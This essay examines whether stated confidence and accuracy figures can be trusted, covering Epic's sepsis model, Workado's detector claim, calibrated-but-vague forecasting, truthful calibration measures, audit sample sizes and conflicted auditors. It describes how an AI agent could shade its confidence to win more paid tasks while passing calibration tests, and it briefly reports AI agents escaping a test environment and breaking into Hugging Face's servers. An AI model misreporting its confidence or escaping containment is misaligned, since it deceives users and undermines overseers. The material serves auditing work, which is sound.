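Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that can damage organs and kill quickly. In 2018 Epic released a model that regularly updated a score for each hospital patient's risk of developing sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

Epic reported its sepsis model's accuracy as an AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that the model scores a patient who develops sepsis higher than one who doesn't. Random guessing would give an AUC of 50%. Epic reported between 76% and 83%, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

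In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) found that the model had an AUC of 63% across 38,455 stays at the university's hospital. It raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases. About 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The researchers plotted predicted against observed risk and judged the calibration poor.

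Much of the gap came from different definitions. Epic had identified sepsis from billing records and dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. Its model was therefore trained to predict the cases doctors recognised, at the time they recognised them. The Michigan team used a definition closer to official ones and excluded scores that came after a clinician had acted, when a warning would be of little use. Karandeep Singh, one of the team, said Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides differed over what counted as sepsis and when it began.

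The model's measured accuracy also depended on the hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the first model produced AUCs from 47% to 83%. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, from the University of Michigan, describes a study of nine hospitals in which the model did worse where sepsis was more common and more patients had cancer or several illnesses. An accurate figure from one hospital could therefore mislead a buyer at another.

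Epic had a clear interest in hospitals adopting its predictive algorithms. *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes an investigation by the news site STAT that found Epic had paid health systems up to $1 million for adopting them. These payments don't show that Epic chose its definitions to make the model look better, so any link between its financial interest and the reported accuracy is an inference.

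Epic defended the model by citing its customers' results, including a 22% fall in sepsis deaths at Prisma Health. Deaths can fall for other reasons, such as better treatment, so this doesn't establish how well the model predicts. In a statement in the AI Incident Database, Epic also said that customers could see the full formula and its accuracy measurements. Hospitals could therefore examine the claim, but people outside them had less information.

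### What Epic changed

Epic released a second version in 2022. The company told Becker's Hospital Review that development had begun in February 2021, before the Michigan results came out. The new version used the international consensus definition of sepsis. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reported that Epic also began recommending that hospitals train the model on their own patients' data before using it.

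Outside tests have since supported Epic's figures for the new version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covers 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, all of which had trained the new version on local data. Its AUC ranged from 82% to 92%, while Epic had reported 83% to 86%. The first version's AUC ranged from 65% to 84% at the same systems.

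Epic still had a stake in adoption. *87 health systems named to Epic's 2026 Honor Roll, Gold Stars*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a $755,000 grant to one health system under a programme that rewards customers for adopting Epic's practices and latest features. So Epic, with much the same interest each time, published one set of figures that failed an outside check and another that passed. Better definitions and local training probably explain most of the difference, but Epic also had more reason to be careful once outsiders were testing its products.

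A good AUC doesn't make a model's scores usable as probabilities, because AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one of the four health systems would have needed an alert threshold of 14, and another a threshold of 37. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) warn in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* that a score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk.

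In their study of 198,494 hospital visits, the average gap between predicted and observed risk was 5 to 7 percentage points, depending on the definition of sepsis. Sepsis occurred in only 1% to 3% of visits, so the average gap was larger than the average risk.

### Workado's 98%

Workado, formerly Content at Scale AI, advertised that its tool could tell AI-written text from human writing with 98.3% accuracy. The tool was free within limits, and from September 2023 to August 2024 the firm also sold unlimited use for $49 a month. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, challenged the claim in 2025.

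According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado did not build or train the model behind the tool. Students in Norway made it for an undergraduate thesis and put it online with their test results. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, whereas Workado's customers mostly wanted to check marketing and other everyday writing. Workado took its 98.3% figure from the students' results on academic text and did no tests of its own on the kind of text its customers submitted.

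The same students had published much worse results for non-academic text. Their best accuracy on a mixture of human and AI writing was 74.5%, and the model identified only 53.2% of the AI-written texts. In its press release, the FTC gave 53% as the accuracy on general-purpose content and said the product "did no better than a coin toss". The complaint supports that figure only as the share of AI-written texts that the model identified.

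The difference matters to anyone using the tool. If both figures come from the same test and half the texts were human-written, the model must have correctly classified about 96% of the human texts, compared with half for a coin toss. On those assumptions, about 93% of the texts it flagged would have been written by AI, but so would a third of the texts it passed as human.

Workado also sold help with rewriting flagged text, so it could have gained from a detector that flagged too much text. The students' model instead missed almost half of the AI writing. Workado controlled how its website presented the results and overstated the tool's accuracy, but these figures give no sign that it skewed the verdicts to sell rewrites.

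The FTC alleged that Workado's claim was false, misleading or unsupported, and did not have to determine why Workado made it. Choosing the best of several published results benefits a seller, but a firm that misunderstood the students' tests might have made the same choice. In the FTC's *Decision and Order* (2025), Workado neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

The final order, which the Commission approved 3–0 in August 2025, bars Workado from making claims about how well its AI-detection products work without competent and reliable evidence. Workado must also describe that evidence on its website within a day of making such a claim, according to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025). Such a description could have warned customers about the 98.3% figure, because it would have had to mention that the test used academic writing.

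## What a calibration test can and cannot detect

It rained after only 5.5% of The Weather Channel's same-day forecasts of a 20% chance of rain, and a simple calibration test exposed the error. A forecaster with something to gain could pass the same test and still mislead people by making its forecasts vaguer than necessary.

Jain and Perchet (2026), in *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, study how much a forecaster can influence a user while still passing a calibration test. In their model, an expert knows the true probabilities and has a stake in what the user does. The user knows nothing about the subject, so he compares past forecasts with results. As long as the record is calibrated, within a margin of error that shrinks over time, he accepts each new forecast as the true probability. If the record fails the test, he ignores the expert, who incurs a heavy penalty.

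In Jain and Perchet's rain example, each day has an 80% chance of matching the day before, wet or dry. The true chance of rain is therefore 80% after a wet day and 20% after a dry one. The table scores three forecasters on the example's ten days, five of which are wet.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | How often it rained | Calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 80% or 20% | 4 of 5, 1 of 5 | Yes | 0.16 |
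| Vague | 60% or 40% | 3 of 5, 2 of 5 | Yes | 0.24 |
| Extreme | 100% or 0% | 4 of 5, 1 of 5 | No | 0.20 |

The extreme forecaster fails the calibration test but has a better Brier score than the vague one, who passes.

The vague forecaster can stay calibrated over a long period by saying 60% on two-thirds of the days when the true chance of rain is 80%, and 40% on the rest. On days when the true chance is 20%, she says 40% two-thirds of the time and 60% otherwise. The chance of rain after a 60% forecast is then 2/3 × 80% + 1/3 × 20% = 60%.

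Jain and Perchet prove that, if the weather follows a stable statistical pattern, the forecasts that can pass in the long run are exactly the "mean-preserving contractions" of the truthful ones. The forecaster can group cases with different true probabilities, as long as she reports the average probability for the group. This brings her forecasts closer together without changing their overall average. A calibration test therefore prevents her from exaggerating, but she can still hide differences between cases.

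### When vagueness pays

Jain and Perchet apply this to a financial platform that forecasts each day whether a market will be high or low. The market stays in the same state from one day to the next 95% of the time, so the true chance of a high market is either 5% or 95%. Sharp forecasts improve the platform's reputation, but vague ones keep users on the site longer, because users keep looking for information until they are 95% sure. With suitable weights on these two benefits, the platform does best by forecasting 15% or 85%.

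On a day when the true chance of a high market is 5%, the forecast is 15% with probability 8/9 and 85% with probability 1/9. On a day when the true chance is 95%, the forecast is 85% with probability 8/9 and 15% with probability 1/9. The two kinds of day are equally common, so the chance of a high market after a 15% forecast is 8/9 × 5% + 1/9 × 95% = 15%. By the same calculation, the chance after an 85% forecast is 85%.

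The truthful and vague versions are both calibrated, but the expected Brier score is worse for the vague version, at 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.1275 compared with 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 for the truthful one. A user who bets on the more likely state every day would be right 85% of the time with the vague version instead of 95%.

The figures are only an illustration, since Jain and Perchet don't estimate the weights from a real platform. If reputation mattered more, the forecasts would be sharper.

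An AI provider that charges by the task could use the same method to sell more. In the earlier example from the Confidence Game, half the tasks are easy (90% chance of success), half are hard (30%), and the user delegates when the chance is above 60%. Out of every 100 tasks, an honest agent is given the 50 easy ones. A dishonest agent could instead forecast 70% on all the easy tasks and 25 of the hard ones, and 30% on the other 25. It would then be given 75 tasks and complete an average of 45 + 7.5 = 52.5 of them, which is exactly 70%.

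The user now delegates 75 tasks. A calibration test would detect no problem, even though the provider's fees rise from $100 to $150 and the user's gain from using the agent falls from $150 to $75.

Learning from experience may not protect her either. Jain and Perchet also consider users who ignore the stated figure and choose whatever has worked best after the same forecast in the past. The expert can do at least as well against these users, and sometimes better. In one example, the expert swaps the meanings of two forecasts halfway through, and the users' long-run averages adjust slowly. A provider could unintentionally cause a similar problem by replacing the model behind a product with a good record, so an auditor should score each version separately.

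### What the system could have said

The Brier score detects vagueness because it is the sum of two parts, which *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) calls the calibration score and the refinement score. The calibration score is the average squared gap between each forecast and how often the event happened when the forecaster gave that forecast. The refinement score measures how much outcomes vary among cases that received the same forecast. Both versions of the financial platform have an expected calibration score of about zero in the long run, but their refinement scores are 0.0475 and 0.1275. Foster and Hart conclude that calibration alone is the wrong test of expertise and recommend the Brier score.

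They also show that poor calibration is fairly easy to repair. If it rains on 40% of the days when a forecaster says 70%, a user can read 70% as 40%. Users can make this correction as they go along by replacing each forecast with the past frequency of rain on days with that forecast. But the correction doesn't help users of the vague platform, whose figures already match the frequencies, so they still can't tell which of the 85% days were really 5% days.

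However, a poor Brier score doesn't prove deliberate vagueness. An honest platform whose best information supported only forecasts of 15% and 85% would also score 0.1275, and nobody can expect to do better than 0.25 on fair coin tosses. The tester therefore needs a benchmark for what the system could have predicted.

For a language model, the benchmark might be its token probabilities, the agreement between its repeated answers, or its stated confidence in a setting where the provider earns nothing. If one of these predicts outcomes much better than the confidence shown to customers, customers are getting less information than the model could give. A tester who had both versions of the financial platform's forecasts would need only about 125 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in Brier scores.

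The provider controls some of these benchmarks. It doesn't control an independent forecaster with similar information, such as the National Weather Service in the comparison with The Weather Channel, but few private AI tasks have one.

### Calibration without knowledge

*Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) proves that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can still be calibrated in the long run if she chooses her forecasts partly at random. If her forecasts were predictable, some sequence of weather could always make her miscalibrated, such as rain on exactly the days when she put the chance below 50%.

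Foster and Hart's earlier paper on forecast-hedging gives a simple method. Suppose a forecaster has said 60% on ten days and it rained on seven of them, one more than forecast. She has also said 70% on ten other days and it rained on five of them, two fewer than forecast. She chooses the next day's forecast at random, saying 60% with probability 2/3 and 70% with probability 1/3.

If it rains, a 60% forecast makes her record at 60% worse, while a 70% forecast makes her record at 70% better. If it stays dry, the effects reverse. With probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, the two effects nearly cancel on average, whatever the weather. Her total error therefore grows much more slowly than the number of forecasts, so her average error becomes very small. Foster and Hart call this "backcasting" because she is correcting her past record rather than predicting anything.

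Foster and Vohra's method works only if the forecaster learns each result before making the next forecast. A model that answers 1,000 test questions and gets no results until the end can't use it, so their result doesn't mean that a model with no predictive skill could pass any fixed test.

But passing a fixed test may require very little knowledge. A model that usually gets 80% of such questions right can pass by saying 80% every time, like the flat agent that said 70% about every task. The provider can easily find that average for a public benchmark, and can make a good guess for a private test if the questions are similar.

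Foster and Vohra's result is more relevant to deployed systems. A coding agent that learns whether each job passed its tests could adjust its later forecasts to keep its overall record calibrated. *Calibration and Expert Testing* (Olszewski, 2015) surveys related results about forecasters who know how they will be tested but not what produces the data. A long calibrated record is therefore weak evidence of expertise unless the forecasts are also sharp.

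### Measures that reward honesty

People act at different thresholds, so a forecaster with a good average score may still mislead some of them. *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) proposes a measure based on the worst case. It compares the forecaster's score with the score from forecasting the overall average rate every time, under every proper scoring rule whose scores stay within fixed limits. The U-calibration error is the largest amount by which the forecaster does worse. If this error is small, no user who acts on the forecasts does much worse than she would with the average rate alone.

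This is a useful guarantee against harmful forecasts, but it doesn't detect vague ones. The average-rate forecaster has no error, and both versions of the financial platform would pass in the long run. Qiao and Zhao (2025) also found in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* that U-calibration can reward a forecaster for exaggerating her uncertainty.

The more common measures have a similar weakness. In *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures*, Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024) found that under existing calibration measures, a forecaster who knows the true probabilities can often score better by reporting different ones. One of these measures is expected calibration error, the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, weighted by how often the forecaster states each probability.

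Suppose a forecaster gives probabilities for 100 fair coin tosses, 100 events that she knows won't happen, and 100 that she knows will. The coin lands heads 55 times. If she is honest, her 50% forecasts are off by 5 points, and since they make up a third of the total, her overall calibration error is 1.7 points. But if she also says 50% for ten of the events she knows won't happen, then 55 of the 110 events she gave 50% will have happened, and misreporting her beliefs will have reduced her error to zero.

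She can't react to results in this way on a fixed test set, but vague forecasts can still improve her score. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) found in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* that replacing every forecast with the average forecast never worsened the score, and often improved it, on all the calibration measures known at the time. A developer who tuned a model to do well on such a measure could therefore make the model's forecasts vaguer even without a commercial motive.

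Hartline and colleagues designed a measure for fixed test sets under which honesty gives the best expected score. It splits the forecasts at a cut-off and, on each side, compares the sum of the stated probabilities with the number of events that happened. It then squares the two differences, adds them and averages the result over all possible cut-offs, with an adjustment for the number of forecasts. Honesty is best because the expected score is a penalty for wrong probabilities plus an amount due to chance that the forecaster can't change.

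Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, extended this approach to questions with several possible answers. They prove that, under a truthful measure, the more informative of two calibrated forecasters never has a worse expected score. The truthful version of the financial platform would therefore beat the vague one on average. Under Hartline and colleagues' measure, though, luck could easily reverse the order on a single test, and adding questions would not help much. The Brier score is better for comparing two models that are already calibrated.

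*Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proves that when a forecaster sees results as she goes, no measure that reliably separates calibrated from miscalibrated forecasters can make honesty exactly optimal. Suppose an honest forecaster says 50% for each of 20 coin tosses, and all of them come up tails. Her record now looks badly miscalibrated, and she could repair it by saying 50% about 20 events that are certain to happen. But the chance of such a run is only about one in a million. The paper also constructs measures under which the advantage of lying is negligible, so the impossibility matters little in practice.

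None of these measures removes the temptation created by a provider's fees.

### How many results an auditor needs

Suppose an auditor collects answers that a model gave with 80% confidence, to check whether about 80% of them are right. With n answers, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / n), and the 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that. A margin of three percentage points requires about 680 answers.

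Even with 680 answers, the auditor would miss a true rate of 77% about half the time, because about half of such samples would give a rate inside the margin. An 80% chance of detecting a three-point shift (80% power) requires about 1,400 answers. The same chance of detecting a three-point difference between two groups, such as answers with and without a fee, requires about 2,800 answers in each, because chance variation affects both groups.

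These numbers apply to one confidence level, so checking ten levels would take roughly ten times as many answers. They also assume that the results are independent. If an agent fails at 50 tasks because of one misunderstanding of a company's software, the auditor learns little more from those failures than from a single one.

Thousands of multiple-choice questions are cheap to run and mark, but long tasks are expensive. Artificial Analysis reported a cost of roughly $10 per task in its main index with Claude Opus 5.5. At about that rate, running 1,400 tasks would cost about $14,000, and checking the work could cost much more. Auditors may therefore be able to rule out large exaggerations on long tasks, but not exaggerations of a few points.

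### How binning changes the result

A model may output many different probabilities, such as 78%, 81% and 83%, with too few answers at each to test separately. Testers therefore group the answers into bins, and the number of bins can greatly change the result.

If a perfectly calibrated model answers 1,000 questions with confidence close to 80%, and the tester sorts the answers into ten bins of 100, chance alone produces an average gap of about 3 points between confidence and accuracy. With 100 bins of ten answers, the average gap is about 10 points. A model that gave exactly 80% every time would have all its answers in one bin and an expected gap of about 1 point, so it would look better calibrated even though its confidence figures were less informative.

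Lu and colleagues found that changing the number of bins can reverse model rankings. They tested image classifiers at different stages of training, using 5 bins and then 2,000. Under the usual measure, the relationship between accuracy and calibration error reversed. The rankings were much more stable under their truthful measures. However, they warn that their guarantees depend on models being nearly calibrated and may not hold for language models after the later stages of training.

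Using very few bins creates the opposite problem, because errors inside a bin can cancel out. If half the answers in a bin have 60% confidence and 70% accuracy, and the other half have 90% confidence and 80% accuracy, the bin looks perfectly calibrated because confidence and accuracy both average 75%. A provider that tried several bin counts could publish the most flattering result, so the tester should fix the bins before seeing any results.

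### Splitting the results by the provider's stake

Errors can also cancel between groups of answers with the same stated confidence. For example, a shopping assistant that earns commission on some products might give 1,000 answers at 80% confidence. Half are favourable claims about products that pay commission, and 70% of these prove right. The other half are favourable claims about rival products, and 90% of these prove right. Overall, 80% of the answers are right, so the assistant passes the test, although it is overconfident about the products that earn it commission and underconfident about their rivals.

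About 60 answers from each group would usually be enough to reveal a difference this large, but only if the auditor tests each group separately. Multicalibration, a similar idea from computer science research on fairness, requires forecasts to be calibrated within many groups as well as overall. To test for a conflict of interest, the auditor should choose the groups in advance, based on how much the provider gains from each answer. If the provider charges by the task, the auditor might compare long, expensive jobs with short ones, or paid use with free use.

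A difference between the groups could still have a cause other than the conflict of interest. Long coding jobs bring in more money than short ones but are also harder, and a model may be more overconfident on hard tasks regardless of who benefits. The auditor could compare tasks of similar difficulty or, better, give the same tasks to the same model with and without a fee.

The auditor should compare Brier scores as well as calibration, because a provider could make its predictions vague only on tasks where vagueness earns it more money. In the coding example, the agent's predictions are calibrated on the paid tasks, but its expected Brier score is 0.21, compared with 0.15 for an honest agent. If the same model scored 0.15 on the same tasks when no fee was involved, the auditor would have good evidence that the fee affected the model's reports. Often only the provider has the records needed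 for this comparison.

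## Auditors chosen and paid by the firms they audit

A provider that wanted to prove its coding agent's 90% figure was honest could hire an outside firm to test it. But the provider might choose and pay the tester, control what it can examine and decide what it may publish. Each of these arrangements gives the tester a reason to please the provider or prevents it from reporting everything it finds. Researchers have studied how auditors are chosen and paid most closely outside AI, especially in a field experiment on pollution auditors in India.

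### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered heavily polluting plants to submit yearly audits by outside firms. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, according to *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). The auditor was supposed to visit three times a year, measure the pollution and report to the plant and the state regulator.

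Plants paid an average of about $480 for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about $800, so many auditors can't have taken all the readings they reported. This happened under rules that looked strict. The regulator could strike off an auditor for false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running.

Working with the regulator, Duflo and colleagues took all 473 plants subject to these audits in two industrial regions and randomly assigned about half of them to a new arrangement for two years.

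| | Normal arrangement | New arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | The researchers assigned one at random |
| Payment | The plant paid, about $480 on average | A central pool paid a flat $900 |
| Repeat checks | Very little oversight | Engineering colleges rechecked 20% of readings on unannounced visits |
| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, pay ranged from $700 to $1,050 depending on accuracy |

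Near the end of the second year, the colleges rechecked plants in both groups. Under the normal arrangement, auditors had reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit for particulates, the fine solids in chimney smoke. They had put 73% of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit. In the rechecks, only 19% of plants were in that range and 59% were above the limit.

Much of this misreporting moved a plant's reading from the wrong side of a threshold to the right side, as a strategic agent does in the Confidence Game. But the rechecks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported, and describing a clean plant as barely compliant doesn't benefit the plant. Duflo and colleagues suggest that some of the error came from auditors writing down a safe number to save the effort of measuring.

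Across all pollutants, auditors under the normal arrangement falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. The new arrangement cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some misreporting continued, since auditors still put 39% of the plants in the narrow band for particulates, compared with 14% in the rechecks.

Some auditing firms worked under both arrangements at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new one. The improvement therefore didn't depend on finding more honest auditors. Customers may likewise learn more about an AI evaluator from the terms on which it works than from its name.

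The plants also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or roughly half that if a few extreme readings are capped. Most of the reduction was in water pollution at the dirtiest plants, which had the most to lose from an accurate report because the regulator could cut off their electricity. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed.

### Four changes at once

Every plant in the new arrangement received all the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment, rechecks or bonuses. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each part separately, and they expected the parts to work badly alone. An auditor who earns more but faces no checks can keep the extra money and go on inventing readings. If the regulator checks auditors but plants still choose them, auditors can still win business by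 being known as lenient.

The bonuses, which began in the second year, may have affected what auditors reported. Reported pollution under the new arrangement had been falling during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses started. The rechecks may also have helped, since auditors at plants under the normal arrangement reported more accurately if the colleges had recently rechecked one of their plants. Neither comparison was randomised, so both are weaker evidence than the main result.

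Gujarat later adopted only part of the package. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), the regulator introduced random assignment and fixed fees in January 2015 but had still not introduced independent on-site rechecks four years later. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither they nor officials can choose who audits whom, as J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* explains. The 80% reduction came from the full package, so the partial reform may have achieved less. The same caution applies to any plan for AI audits that changes only who pays.

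### Who pays for bond ratings

Credit rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds, so a rating is close to a probability expressed in letters. Investors used to pay for the ratings. Moody's began charging the borrowers (the bond issuers) in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) uses this four-year gap to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds under different payment systems.

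When only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose by an average of about a fifth of a rating category, and the difference disappeared. The rise lowered issuers' interest rates by roughly 0.1 percentage points. It occurred only where expected fees were higher or credit quality was lower, which Jiang and colleagues used as measures of a greater conflict of interest.

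This meets much of the test for shading, because the ratings moved in the payer's favour when the agency acquired a stake, and did so where the stake was large. But S&P's earlier ratings may have been too harsh. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) finds that, after the same switch, agencies paid by issuers predicted default more accurately and promptly, relative to agencies paid by investors. It argues that the contract with the issuer gave the agency better access to private information. Both effects could be real, since an agency might get better at telling good borrowers from bad ones and still rate those that paid most slightly too high.

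Other researchers argue that agencies resist pressure from issuers because their business depends on a reputation for accuracy. *Testing Conflicts of Interest at Bond Rating Agencies with Market Anticipation* (Covitz and Harrison, 2004) studied about 2,000 rating changes and concluded that reputation influenced agencies more than the conflict of interest did. Penn State's *For credit rating agencies, reputation matters* describes a later study of 537 companies from 2003 to 2015. Agencies rated the riskier companies more accurately, which the researchers attribute to agencies wanting to avoid the embarrassment of giving a good rating to a company that soon goes bankrupt.

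An evaluator that approved an inflated confidence figure would run less risk to its reputation than an auditor whose client went bankrupt, because a bankruptcy is public and the evidence against the evaluator would be scattered among thousands of customers. Reputation probably restrains AI evaluators most on public benchmarks, where others can repeat the test.

Payment by users doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Qin and Zhou's *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?* found that S&P, which issuers pay, was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, which investors pay. Fitch, which issuers also pay, was less strict than Egan-Jones and no more accurate.

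### FrontierMath and its funder

The Gujarat experiment changed how auditors were paid and how they were selected at the same time, and the ratings studies are mainly about payment. Neither tests the effect of access or of permission to publish. In Gujarat, auditors under both arrangements visited the plants and sent their reports to the regulator. Access and publication have both been disputed in AI evaluation, but the evidence comes from individual cases with no comparison group.

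FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research institute Epoch AI created to test AI models. On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them. Epoch revealed only then that OpenAI had supported the benchmark. In *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a contractor complained that many of the people working on the problems had not known about OpenAI's support.

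In January 2025, Epoch AI set out the terms of its agreement with OpenAI in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had the problems and their solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch was still finalising, for which it would get only the problems. Epoch could publish test results for any model, but it needed OpenAI's permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. It had asked for that permission before launching the benchmark in November 2024 and received it shortly before the o3 announcement. Epoch could have told contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work, but admits that it didn't do so systematically.

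Fortune (2025) reported that Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised and said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train models on the problems. A firm can benefit from a test without training on it, as several people replied on LessWrong. It can score many versions of a model during development and keep whichever does best. With a calibration test, it could also learn the model's average success rate and pass by giving that figure as every prediction.

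Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025 and got a score of about 10%, compared with the 25% OpenAI had claimed (Gülen, 2025, *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"*). The gap doesn't show that OpenAI cheated, because its figure may have been right for a model that customers couldn't buy. BusinessGhana quotes an OpenAI employee as saying that the released model was tuned more for speed and everyday use than the one demonstrated in December. It also quotes Epoch as noting that the two tests may have used different sets of problems, one of 180 and the other of 290.

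The April result is also evidence in Epoch AI's favour. Epoch had taken OpenAI's money, but its contract left it free to publish test results, and it published one that embarrassed OpenAI. In June 2026, Epoch corrected errors in 42% of the problems. It now discloses on its benchmark page that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and still has exclusive access to part of it.

### Choosing which results to publish

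An honest evaluator can still mislead people if the firm it evaluates chooses which results to publish. The website Chatbot Arena publishes a ranking of models based on votes from visitors, who compare answers from two unnamed models and pick the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reported that a few large firms had privately tested many versions of their models there and published only the scores they chose. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4.

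Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if no version is better than the others. If 27 versions are equally good and luck typically moves each score by 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. A firm that tested only one version would not get this advantage.

The site's operators replied that any firm could submit models for private testing, so those that submitted fewer were not treated unfairly. They said they had announced the policy openly, and they disputed some of the study's figures and its simulations. Versions of a model do differ in quality, and a firm that finds and releases its best one has done nothing wrong. The luck in that version's score would fade if the site then ranked it on new votes alone. But equal access to private testing wouldn't make the published scores accurate, because firms with more versions to test would still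 gain more from luck. Several of the critics had an interest too, since they worked at Cohere, which sells competing models.

A provider could do the same with calibration by commissioning ten confidential audits, with different questions or wordings, and publishing only the most flattering. Each auditor would have told the truth. Paying the auditors from a central pool would not prevent this if the provider could still withhold the other nine reports.

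### OpenAI, METR and three dismissals

Evaluators who investigate a firm's internal conduct also depend on its employees for information. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and METR published a report in late August.

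On 9 October, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the two sides give different reasons. OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further details of what the researchers had done.

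Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. He also said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three of them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three said that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. They also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to allow outside safety monitors into the company.

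The public evidence doesn't show which account is right. A company can have good reasons to restrict what its staff share with outsiders, even an evaluator it has invited, and the three researchers may have broken a reasonable rule. But OpenAI hasn't said publicly what the breach was, so other employees may find it hard to tell which conversations with an evaluator are safe. The three said they feared that communications about their dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement about safety.

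METR had published its report before the dismissals became public, so any such effect would fall mainly on later investigations. An auditor of confidence figures would face the same difficulty. It might need an engineer to explain why a new version of a model produces higher confidence figures than the last one, or to mention an unpublished internal test. If the engineer is afraid to answer, the auditor can use only what the provider chooses to hand over.

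## Proposals for independent calibration audits of AI systems

Most proposals for outside audits of AI companies concern severe dangers, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control over AI systems. An engineer would learn little from such an audit about whether her coding agent is right 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. A few researchers have proposed checks on calibration, but mainly as technical methods, not as plans for an independent auditor.

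### Plans for auditing AI companies

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of audit for the companies that build the most advanced models. They loosely estimate that an audit at the lowest level would take weeks or a few months and cost $300,000 to $600,000, while one at the next level would take months and cost $1 million or more. Audits at the two highest levels would cost several million dollars a year, and nobody can carry them out yet.

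The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for providers to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its terms for outside testing are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which its drafters expected to apply to only 5 to 15 providers.

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed licensed private regulators. A government would decide what outcomes it wanted, license private firms to achieve them, and require AI companies to buy these firms' services.

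| | Brundage and colleagues | EU code | Licensed private regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who audits | Accredited firms or non-profits | Outside evaluators whom the provider appoints | The regulator that the company hires |
| Who pays | Undecided, but not the audited company at high assurance levels | Presumably the provider | The company |
| Access | Several versions of the model at the lowest level, with more internal records at higher ones | Whatever the test needs, including the model's internals where appropriate | Would depend on the licence |
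| What the public sees | A summary that the auditor confirms is fair | A summary of the provider's own report | Would depend on the licence |
| Is calibration a named risk? | No | No | Only if the government made it a target |

Some of these audits could still cover overconfidence. Brundage and colleagues include harm from a system with an "unreliable performance profile", and the EU code lists a tendency to hallucinate as a possible source of risk. But both focus on severe harm. When Brundage and colleagues compared their risk categories with 300 recent incidents, they excluded those without very significant harm, such as a machine-learning book with made-up citations. An agent that claims 90% when it should claim 80% might cost thousands of customers a little money each, and no single loss would be large enough to count.

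The proposed access would suit a calibration test well. Even at the lowest level, auditors would get several versions of a model along with its internal probabilities, so they could compare the model before and after the training that shaped its stated confidence. Outsiders usually can't make this comparison.

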